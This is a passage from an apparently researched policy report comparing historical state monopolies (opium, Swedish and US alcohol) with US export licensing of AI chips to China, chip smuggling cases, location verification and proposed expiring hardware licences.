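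The economics of addiction also made it easier for officials to believe that they could limit sales and keep the money. The economist Jan van Ours studied official opium sales in the Dutch East Indies between 1923 and 1938 and estimated that a 10% price rise cut consumption by about 7% in the short run and about 10% in the long run. The short-run effect on revenue would be:

1.10 × 0.93 = 1.023

Higher prices would raise revenue by about 2% at first, but it would later fall back to roughly where it started. A finance department could therefore support higher prices at almost no cost, but it would lose money immediately if it struck users off the register. Official sales figures exclude smuggled opium, so some users who seemed to have cut down may have switched to buying from smugglers.

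A weaker version of the claim about dependence holds up. Opium revenue probably delayed the end of the trade by decades and pushed governments towards the restrictions that cost the treasury least, but officials still saw the harm and restricted sales.

### Sweden's shops without a profit motive

In 1865 the Swedish city of Gothenburg gave its spirits trade to a company with capped dividends, and most of the surplus went to the city. Other towns copied the arrangement, and critics soon complained that town councils had come to depend on the revenue from spirits. Sweden later took the profits from the towns and gave each approved buyer a ration book that limited monthly purchases of spirits. In 1955 it abolished rationing and merged the local companies into Systembolaget, the state-owned chain that still has the monopoly.

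Systembolaget, Sweden's state-owned alcohol retailer, is the only business allowed to sell wine, spirits and full-strength beer to take away, except that since 2025 producers may sell small amounts to visitors. It runs about 450 stores with short opening hours and offers no discounts. Its profit goes to the state, but the government gets most of its alcohol revenue from excise duty, which it would also collect from private shops. The people who run the stores therefore have little reason to push sales.

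Private companies make and import nearly everything sold by Systembolaget, Sweden's state alcohol retailer. Until Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, another state company, Vin & Sprit, had the sole right to import alcohol and make spirits. EU membership ended that monopoly and made it uncertain whether the state shops could survive.

Harry Franzén, a grocer, tested Sweden's alcohol monopoly by selling wine without a licence on the day the country joined the EU. Sweden prosecuted him, and the national court asked the European Court of Justice whether the monopoly broke EU law. In October 1997 the court ruled that Sweden could keep it. Systembolaget, the state retailer, chose its products by criteria that did not depend on their origin, and a supplier it rejected could appeal to an independent board. But the court struck down the licences Sweden required of importers, because the fees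 and other conditions put foreign products at a disadvantage. In 2007 it also ruled, in Rosengren, that Sweden could not stop people from ordering alcohol from other EU countries for personal use.

An outside court could thus make a state monopoly open its supply chain without abolishing the monopoly. Neither the Atomic Energy Commission nor Intelsat had to satisfy a foreign court that it was treating suppliers fairly.

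Sweden's alcohol monopoly, Systembolaget, also became less able to exclude other sellers after 1995. As Sweden relaxed its limits on how much alcohol travellers could bring home, many Swedes drove to Denmark or Germany to buy it more cheaply. Systembolaget kept its monopoly within Sweden but supplied a smaller share of the alcohol Swedes drank.

### American states that sell liquor

When the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, *Toward Liquor Control*, a book commissioned by John D. Rockefeller Jr., recommended state-run shops to take private profit out of the trade. Seventeen states, known as *control states*, still control the wholesale trade in spirits. Some, such as Pennsylvania and Utah, also own shops, while others, such as Iowa, leave retail to private firms.

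Public ownership has not always removed the profit motive. New Hampshire's state liquor monopoly puts large stores next to interstate highways and advertises low prices to drivers from Massachusetts. It competes for customers from neighbouring states much as a private chain would, and those states have to deal with the consequences.

### What happens when a state gives up its shops

The broadest evidence comes from a 2012 review by Robert Hahn and colleagues for the Community Guide, an American public health project. They collected 17 studies of places that had allowed private shops to sell a drink previously under state monopoly. Sales of that drink rose by a median of 44%, while sales of other alcoholic drinks fell by about 2%. The middle half of the results ranged from about 5% to over 120%. Many cases involved wine, which had sold little before, so a large percentage increase did not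 always mean a large increase in drinking.

Studies of Iowa show how much the estimated effect of closing state liquor shops can depend on the method. The state closed its retail shops in 1987 but remained the wholesaler. Harold Holder and Alexander Wagenaar analysed sales over time and found that spirits sales rose by about 10%. Other researchers used a longer run of data and argued that there was no lasting increase.

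Washington State voters approved Initiative 1183 in November 2011, after the retailer Costco spent over $20 million campaigning for it. Private shops took over from state shops on 1 June 2012, and the number of outlets selling spirits rose from about 330 to over 1,400. The state replaced the income from its shops with new fees, including a 17% fee on each private shop's spirits sales.

Supporters of privatization had expected lower prices. William Kerr and colleagues compared Washington's old state prices with those in the new private shops and found that prices had risen by an average of about 15% for a standard 750 ml bottle and about 5% for a 1.75-litre bottle. Shops just across the border in Oregon and Idaho gained customers. Later telephone surveys by Kerr's group found no clear increase in drinking in Washington.

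Washington's experience shows that a state can give up retailing and still protect its revenue, which weakens the financial argument for owning the shops. It does not show that privatisation is harmless. Spirits became easier to buy but also more expensive, and the two changes probably offset each other, so the results don't predict what would happen in a state that opened more shops and kept prices the same.

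Sweden provides a rare test in the opposite direction, because it allowed grocery shops to sell medium-strength beer in 1965 and withdrew permission in 1977. Mats Ramstedt compared hospital records from before and after the withdrawal and found that alcohol-related admissions among teenagers fell by about a fifth. Other things changed in Sweden during those years, but the withdrawal is a more plausible explanation because the drop occurred among people who had drunk a lot of this beer.

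### Why some monopolies stayed under control

A monopoly can last a long time without working well. The French salt monopoly lasted more than four centuries despite smuggling along its borders, because the crown needed the money. Systembolaget, the Swedish alcohol monopoly, has had less trouble, partly because buyers have less to gain by going elsewhere. Swedes can save money by driving to Germany, but the price gap is far smaller than the 20 to 1 ratio between salt prices in Anjou and Brittany. Systembolaget also sells to any adult who is old enough and sober, so few people have no legal supplier.

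How the government collects its money also matters. The French company kept every extra livre it collected, and colonial governments paid for roads and salaries out of opium sales. Sweden relies on a tax, which it could collect without owning the shops. But Sweden is a rich country whose citizens mostly trust the government, and the same shops might do worse in a state as poor and unpopular as eighteenth-century France.

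Consumer goods are a poor guide to AI in several ways. Salt and opium get used up, so smugglers have to keep bringing more, and guards who miss nine loads out of ten still catch many people over a year. A rival needs to steal a model's weights only once. Chips fall in between, because they last for years but a useful cluster takes thousands of them. A monopoly on frontier compute might also have only a few hundred large customers, which would be far easier to inspect and fine than the households of Anjou. But fines would not deter the foreign governments it refused to supply.

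The risk of revenue dependence carries over better to AI compute, because it comes from the seller's budget, not the product. A government that takes a share of chip sales, as the United States has arranged to do with some exports to China, has a financial reason to approve them. A flat fee for each licence application, charged whether or not the licence is granted, would avoid this but raise much less money.

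## US licensing of AI chip sales to China and third countries

Since October 2022 the US government has decided which foreign customers may buy the most advanced AI chips. This is the closest working example of a state controlling who may buy frontier compute, though it is not a monopoly, because American customers need no permit. American export law covers almost every advanced AI chip made outside China.

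The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences. It can regulate chips made in Taiwan under the *foreign direct product rule*, which treats a foreign-made chip as American for export purposes if its makers used certain American software or machinery. TSMC needs both, and it complies because a company that breaks the rule can lose access to American technology.

### Thresholds and country quotas, 2022–2025

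The first controls set two thresholds. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, now called *total processing performance* (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

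312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could export it to China without a licence. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on processing power per area of silicon, so the A800 now needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits, with about 15% of the H100's processing score but very fast memory.

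In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and to export the weights of some closed models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule placed few limits on sales to eighteen close allies and blocked almost all sales to countries under a US arms embargo. Each of the roughly 120 other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, had a basic quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips at about 15,800 TPP each. Companies that accepted strict security conditions could get more.

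The rule was the closest the United States has come to rationing the world's compute, but no quota took effect. Companies would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

Until late 2025, US officials by default refused licences to sell China chips as powerful as the H100. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms and took effect on 15 January.

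Officials now review an application case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so the Bureau seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score far higher.

The exporter must first certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that anyone could honestly certify this, because the H200 needs the same TSMC production process and packaging as Blackwell, and TSMC's chief executive had said advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Nvidia sold chips under the rule anyway. It may have used chips it had already made, or officials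 may have interpreted the condition loosely. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because American law keeps licence applications confidential.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. The laboratory must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. This condition is probably the easiest to enforce because it concerns the chip, not its future owner.

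The customer checks are much weaker. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other countries. Military users may not have access. CNAS calls it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to report customers against the Communist Party's wishes, when Chinese law requires companies to help the military. Once the chips are in China, US officials are unlikely to find out who uses them.

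The easier review applied only to chips going from the United States to customers in China and Macau. Licence applications for chips going to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bureau confirmed the licence requirement covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

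### How many chips the cap allowed

The rule also capped the volume. For each model of chip, the total processing power sent to China could not exceed half of what American customers had bought for use at home since the model went on sale. CNAS estimated what this meant for the H200:

- Sold worldwide: 2,000,000
- Sold to American customers: 85% × 2,000,000 = 1,700,000
- Cap for China: 50% × 1,700,000 = 850,000

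Including AMD's MI325X chips, the total was equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s. According to the figures CNAS had at the time, that was almost as much compute as OpenAI was using worldwide in October 2025.

Both inputs are rough. CNAS started from Epoch AI's count of 4.3 million H100s and H200s and inferred the H200's share from the date it went on sale. The 85% is the American share of all AI computing power outside China in early 2025, and the American share of H200s may have been different. If American customers had bought 70% of the H200s, the cap would have been 700,000.

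The cap on H200s barely grows because American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips, while American compute has been roughly tripling every year. But the same formula would allow far more computing power into China if officials applied it to Blackwell chips. The Bureau can also change the cap at any time. It issued the rule without seeking public comment, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows, and the Act also exempts its decisions from most ordinary court review.

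### A 25% charge collected as a tariff

Trump allowed the sales on the condition that the US government receive a quarter of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from any state, and the 2018 Act forbids any fee for considering a licence application. Even the flat application fee suggested in the previous section would therefore need a new law.

On 14 January Trump instead imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. TSMC could have shipped H200s straight from Taiwan to China, but the testing requirement brings them through the United States. CNAS thinks the requirement may be a way around the constitutional limit.

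The legal objection is that a tax on goods that enter the country only to leave again amounts to an export tax. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that the government could not collect a port charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value rather than the cost of the port's services. The government can reply that its tariff is due when the chips arrive, and that a Taiwanese chip passing through a laboratory is not an export from any American state. It would have had more trouble defending an earlier deal, in which Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia was the obvious company to challenge either charge in court, but it had lobbied for permission to sell the chips.

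The charge has raised little money so far. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. A 25% charge on all of those sales would have raised $600 million, or about 0.05% of federal revenue in a typical quarter. That is probably too little to make American officials depend on chip sales as colonial governments depended on opium, though a similar charge on Blackwell chips could raise much more.

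### China turns the chips away

The US approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In January, however, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the Chinese government told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". By July the government was reportedly ready to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models, but wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

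By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing rather than Washington was holding these chips back.

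The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, over six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. In August Nvidia had described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero. Nvidia may still have owned many of the chips, or the sources may have overstated the number.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Nvidia was also under heavy political pressure in the United States by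 then.

Chinese companies still wanted computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to be sold legally. The cards' total list price was over $35 billion. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

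If the earlier price of about $300,000 is close to normal, the premium is $600,000 per server, or $75,000 per chip. With the invented figures from the first section ($3,000 to conceal each chip and a $100,000 penalty), the authorities would have to detect 72% of diverted chips to make smuggling unprofitable.

### Smuggling cases and Megaspeed

The Justice and Commerce departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. In one case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used hairdryers to loosen the serial-number labels on real Nvidia servers, then stuck them on dummy machines to hide that the real ones had gone to China, as Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas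 access* (2026) reports. An inspector who only counted machines and read their labels would not have detected such a swap.

Even if every charge is proven, the cases probably cover only part of the smuggling. If more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, as estimated, that year's trade was worth several billion dollars.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and that US officials suspect of helping Chinese companies obtain Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The authorities have announced no charges, and nobody has established wrongdoing, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Megaspeed says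 it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, in a statement relayed by HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

Senator Maria Cantwell accuses the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The New York Times has also reported allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to weaken the chip rules. It found that the company due to run a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese technology group is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. Trump has defended Lutnick, saying that he wanted to avoid damaging relations with China. Whether or not these claims are true, the licensing official's own interests matter because a single department could decide, largely in private,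 which multibillion-dollar sales went ahead.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

The October 2023 rule barred a Chinese company from buying advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia but did not expressly bar a Malaysian company from buying them and renting time on them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

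A US rule of 19 November 2026 restricts both exporting advanced chips and renting remote access to them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Amazon and Google can therefore keep supplying their own data centres there, although the exemption requires monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates also require a licence, except those to approved entities.

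Anywhere in the world, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Existing data centres have 90 days to get one. The limit equals about 750 H100s, which is tiny by frontier standards. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training compute above which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights.

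The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips in each of twenty unconnected data centres. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model but adequate for running models the company had already trained. The Bureau also exempted systems that recommend products and videos, which run on the same kinds of chips, so a licensing officer may have to check what a customer's chips are used for. The American advisers of 1946 wanted a monopoly of nuclear material partly to avoid having to make that kind of check.

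The Bureau now says its 2023 rule has always prohibited this kind of renting. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls several of the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. If the Bureau is right, companies that built data centres under the common reading of the law have been breaking it for three years.

The Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Lutnick of resisting tougher limits. Another part of the government could thus overrule the department that licenses chip sales, but only because the president allowed it.

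Refusing a sale costs a supplier much less when demand exceeds supply. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, but Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has little say over chip licences under current law. The AI Overwatch Act would give it a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the act would also bar the government from licensing chips as powerful as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the White House has added provisions against renting chips through overseas data centres.

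The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose US controls on those countries' companies if the talks failed. An earlier version would have banned ASML and other suppliers from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened the ban to a requirement for American permission. ASML still expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

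The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing power, as The Standard explains. The Bureau can currently regulate rentals only through its controls on the chips in a data centre. A company that challenged the November rule could argue that Congress never authorised the Bureau to control rentals directly.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the annual defence bill that would carry these measures. The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206, but both chambers must approve the negotiated text before it goes to the president. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking. She does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them,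 though the AI Overwatch Act partly overlaps with it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed at this stage.

### Did the controls slow China or help Huawei?

Chinese AI companies have said that the chip shortage is the main obstacle to their progress, and the tripling of H200 prices supports this claim. CNAS estimated in January that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, the average of two very different forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, equivalent to about 230,000 H200s, while Bloomberg's figures come to about 560,000. Even the higher forecast is only a third of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025.

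The main argument that the controls helped China's chip industry is that they shifted Chinese demand to domestic chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Huawei overtook Nvidia in China after the H20 controls, and it can now spend the income from its sales there on developing better chips.

Beijing held back the H200 even after Washington had approved it, which weakens Huang's argument. It had also been subsidising its own chip industry for years before 2022. Huang could reply that Beijing had learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that an offer in 2026 came too late. Both explanations fit the evidence, so it is hard to say how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused.

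Gaining customers does not necessarily give Huawei more chips to sell. SemiAnalysis based its forecast on a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts. Huawei's sales also overstate what Chinese factories could make, because some of its past supply came from abroad. It probably obtained nearly three million chips from TSMC by using another company, Sophgo, as a front.

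The controls have therefore probably deprived China of a lot of computing power so far, while giving it a stronger reason to build a complete supply chain of its own. The missing part that is hardest to build is a machine like ASML's. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but that it had not yet produced a working chip.

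## The Chip Security Act and licences enforced in hardware

American officials rely mainly on paperwork and occasional visits to track AI chips that have left the United States. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass in December 2026, would make exporters show that their chips have not gone to a forbidden country, but it would not give anyone the power to switch off chips that had. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, wants to go further and make advanced chips stop working unless their owners keep renewing a licence.

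### Three ways to check on an exported chip

The original *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later version of the bill, allows a year and names three verification methods.

The first is inspection, in which someone regularly visits the data centre and counts the chips. The inspector would have to check more than the labels, since smugglers have allegedly moved real labels onto dummy machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests video tours as a cheaper substitute but warns that they are easier to stage.

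Under the second method, attestation, an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that the department trusts periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips. The American company must certify that it keeps continuous control of them, including during repair and disposal. This would suit Amazon in its own Malaysian data centre, but it depends on the company's records and honesty. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's disclosures to the government of its sales to Megaspeed were about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

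The third method is a location signal. The chip responds to a message from a server at a known place, and the delay gives the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

The department could accept other methods and demand stronger ones in riskier countries. It could also keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user. None of this would apply to chips inside the United States.

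The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The official cost estimate, CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimates that this version would require only ten more federal employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could not inspect the world's data centres, so companies would have to do most of the checking.

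Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that negotiators on the defence bill changed the Act very little. They had not released the text as of 4 December. If the Act keeps Huizenga's deadlines and becomes law in mid-December, the department must propose rules by September 2027 and finish them by December 2027.

### Measuring distance by delay

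A signal cannot travel faster than light. If a chip replies within time t, the distance d between it and the server is at most:

d = (signal speed × t) / 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. For a reply within 10 milliseconds:

- Longest round trip: 200 km × 10 = 2,000 km
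- Greatest distance: 2,000 km ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies this quickly cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away. A radio link carries signals about 50% faster than fibre, which raises the limit to 1,500 km, still well short of Hainan.

The chip looks farther away than it is because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. A fast reply can therefore rule out China, but a slow one could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore on a congested network. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps. Ruling out China is harder near the border, because for a data centre 100 km from China, even a server in the same building would need a reply within one millisecond.

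The chip also has to prove its identity, or another machine could answer for it. Recent Nvidia chips can sign their replies with a secret key, and researchers have demonstrated the method on the H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, which worked up to 100% of the time in small tests. Nobody knows yet whether it would work as well with millions of chips.

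Satellite positioning is more precise than signal delay but easier to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, when the chips are in crates and cannot respond to location checks, so the checks would miss the diversion itself. But if a buyer's chips never send a signal from the approved site, officials at least have a reason to visit. Huizenga's version of the bill lets the department require a report when a check fails, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

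### What Nvidia said it could build

In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would still be easy to fool, according to former staff members in a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

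Foster says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that its representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

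Foster is promoting the bill, so Nvidia's software is better evidence than his recollection. Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location tool by December 2025, three months before the trade group called tracking untested. The tool, now part of software called Fleet Intelligence, estimates a chip's position from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains. Customers could choose whether to install it.

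On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

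The objection that Nvidia could not build the tracking has therefore largely been answered. The objection that smugglers could fool it is stronger, because software that works for willing customers has not been tested against a determined smuggler. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

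Cost is probably a minor problem. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in September 2026 that location signals were the cheapest of the Act's three methods. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### Licences that expire

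In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and also to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act covers only the tracking. He now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, which the chip would have to verify before it could connect. An expiring licence of this kind could work as follows:

1. The designer builds a public key into each chip. The chip can use this key to check the issuer's signature but not to forge it.
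2. The issuer, who holds the matching signing key, signs a licence that names one chip and an expiry date.
3. When the chip starts, and at intervals afterwards, it checks the signature, the name and the date. If any of them is wrong, it does not run.
4. Before the licence expires, the owner applies for a new one. The issuer may first demand a location check or an inspection.
5. If the issuer declines, the chip stops when the old licence runs out.

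Disconnecting the chip from the internet does not help a smuggler, because the issuer never has to send a shutdown command. But the chip needs either a clock that its owner cannot turn back or a counter that tracks how much work it has done.

Expiring licences also deter diversion by reducing the premium a barred customer will pay, because the chip will soon stop working. Location checks instead raise p, the chance of detection in the diversion inequality. But even certain detection will not deter a shell company with $20,000 of seizable assets per chip if it can earn the $75,000 premium that H200s reached in China.

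Suppose a chip lasts four years (1,460 days) and is equally useful throughout. Its normal price is $37,500, and a barred customer would pay $112,500 to use it for all four years.

- Share of the chip's life under a 90-day licence: 90 ÷ 1,460 = 6.2%
- Value to the barred customer: 6.2% × $112,500 = about $6,900
- Premium (R): $6,900 − $37,500 = −$30,600

The smuggler would lose money on every chip. Even a one-year licence would make the chip worth only about $28,100 to the barred customer. But chips lose value as newer ones appear. If half the value came in the first year, a year's use would be worth $56,250 and smuggling would be profitable again. The calculation also assumes that nobody can bypass the check. Even if nobody can, a foreign government might buy the chips at a loss.

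A seller can get much the same control without special chips by renting out computing time.

| | Who holds the chip | How the seller cuts off a customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with location checks | The customer | It cannot | A smuggler may accept being caught |
| Sale with an expiring licence | The customer | It declines to renew | The customer has years to attack the chip |
| Rental | The seller | It closes the account at once | The real user may hide behind another company |

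Renting is safer for the seller because the hardware stays in its building, but customers give up more because they have to run their work on someone else's machines, often in another country. An expiring licence is closer to the leases on American reactor fuel after 1954, except that the Atomic Energy Commission had to physically collect its uranium.

### Chips that enforce conditions

A simple licence can only let a chip run or stop it from running. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware that could also limit what a customer does with the chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

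*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a design that would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervising processor could count the chip's calculations and stop a training run at an agreed limit, or prove to outsiders that the run had stayed below the limit without showing them the model. Officials might one day use such hardware to check whether a rented chip is running a recommendation system, which the American rule of November 2026 exempts.

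In 2025 this was still a concept. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the parts into new chips, fitting them to existing ones, or changing only the chip's firmware (its built-in software). A firmware change could be ready much sooner than a new chip but would probably be easier for a determined owner to bypass. The Chip Security Act would not speed up the hardware versions much, because Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip.

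All these designs must withstand an owner who can study the chip in private for years. If one owner finds a way around the protection, others may be able to use it on every chip of the same model. A chip monopoly would probably also need inspectors, as Urenco's sealed centrifuges do.

### Who could switch off an ally's chips

Expiring licences would give their issuer great power over honest customers. Suppose an American agency licensed every advanced chip in an allied country for 90 days at a time, with expiry dates spread evenly. If the agency stopped renewing during a trade dispute, half the country's chips would be off within 45 days. Iran lost access to Eurodif's uranium because the plant was in France, but with expiring licences a government could lose the use of machines it owned on its own soil. With one-year licences, half the chips would still be running after six months, but smuggled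 chips would also run longer.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require them, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

His version also keeps export licensing's existing confidentiality and exemption from most court review. If a future licence law did the same, a foreign company whose chips had stopped might never learn why and might have no court to appeal to. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons and letting chips keep running during an appeal.

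Anyone who stole the signing key could license any smuggled chip, and could also shut down lawful ones if the same key authorised shutdown commands or firmware changes. The issuer would then have to replace the key in every chip. Splitting the key among several governments would make it harder to steal or abuse, and some consortium proposals include shared kill switches for a similar reason.

Nvidia's security chief argued in 2025 that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers". Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but the risk is real. Even tracking without a kill switch may put buyers off. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would make American AI technology look as if Washington controlled it. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. But for now, buyers of AI chips have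 fewer alternatives than buyers of American uranium enrichment had in the 1970s.

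## Keeping copyable information exclusive: cryptography and model weights

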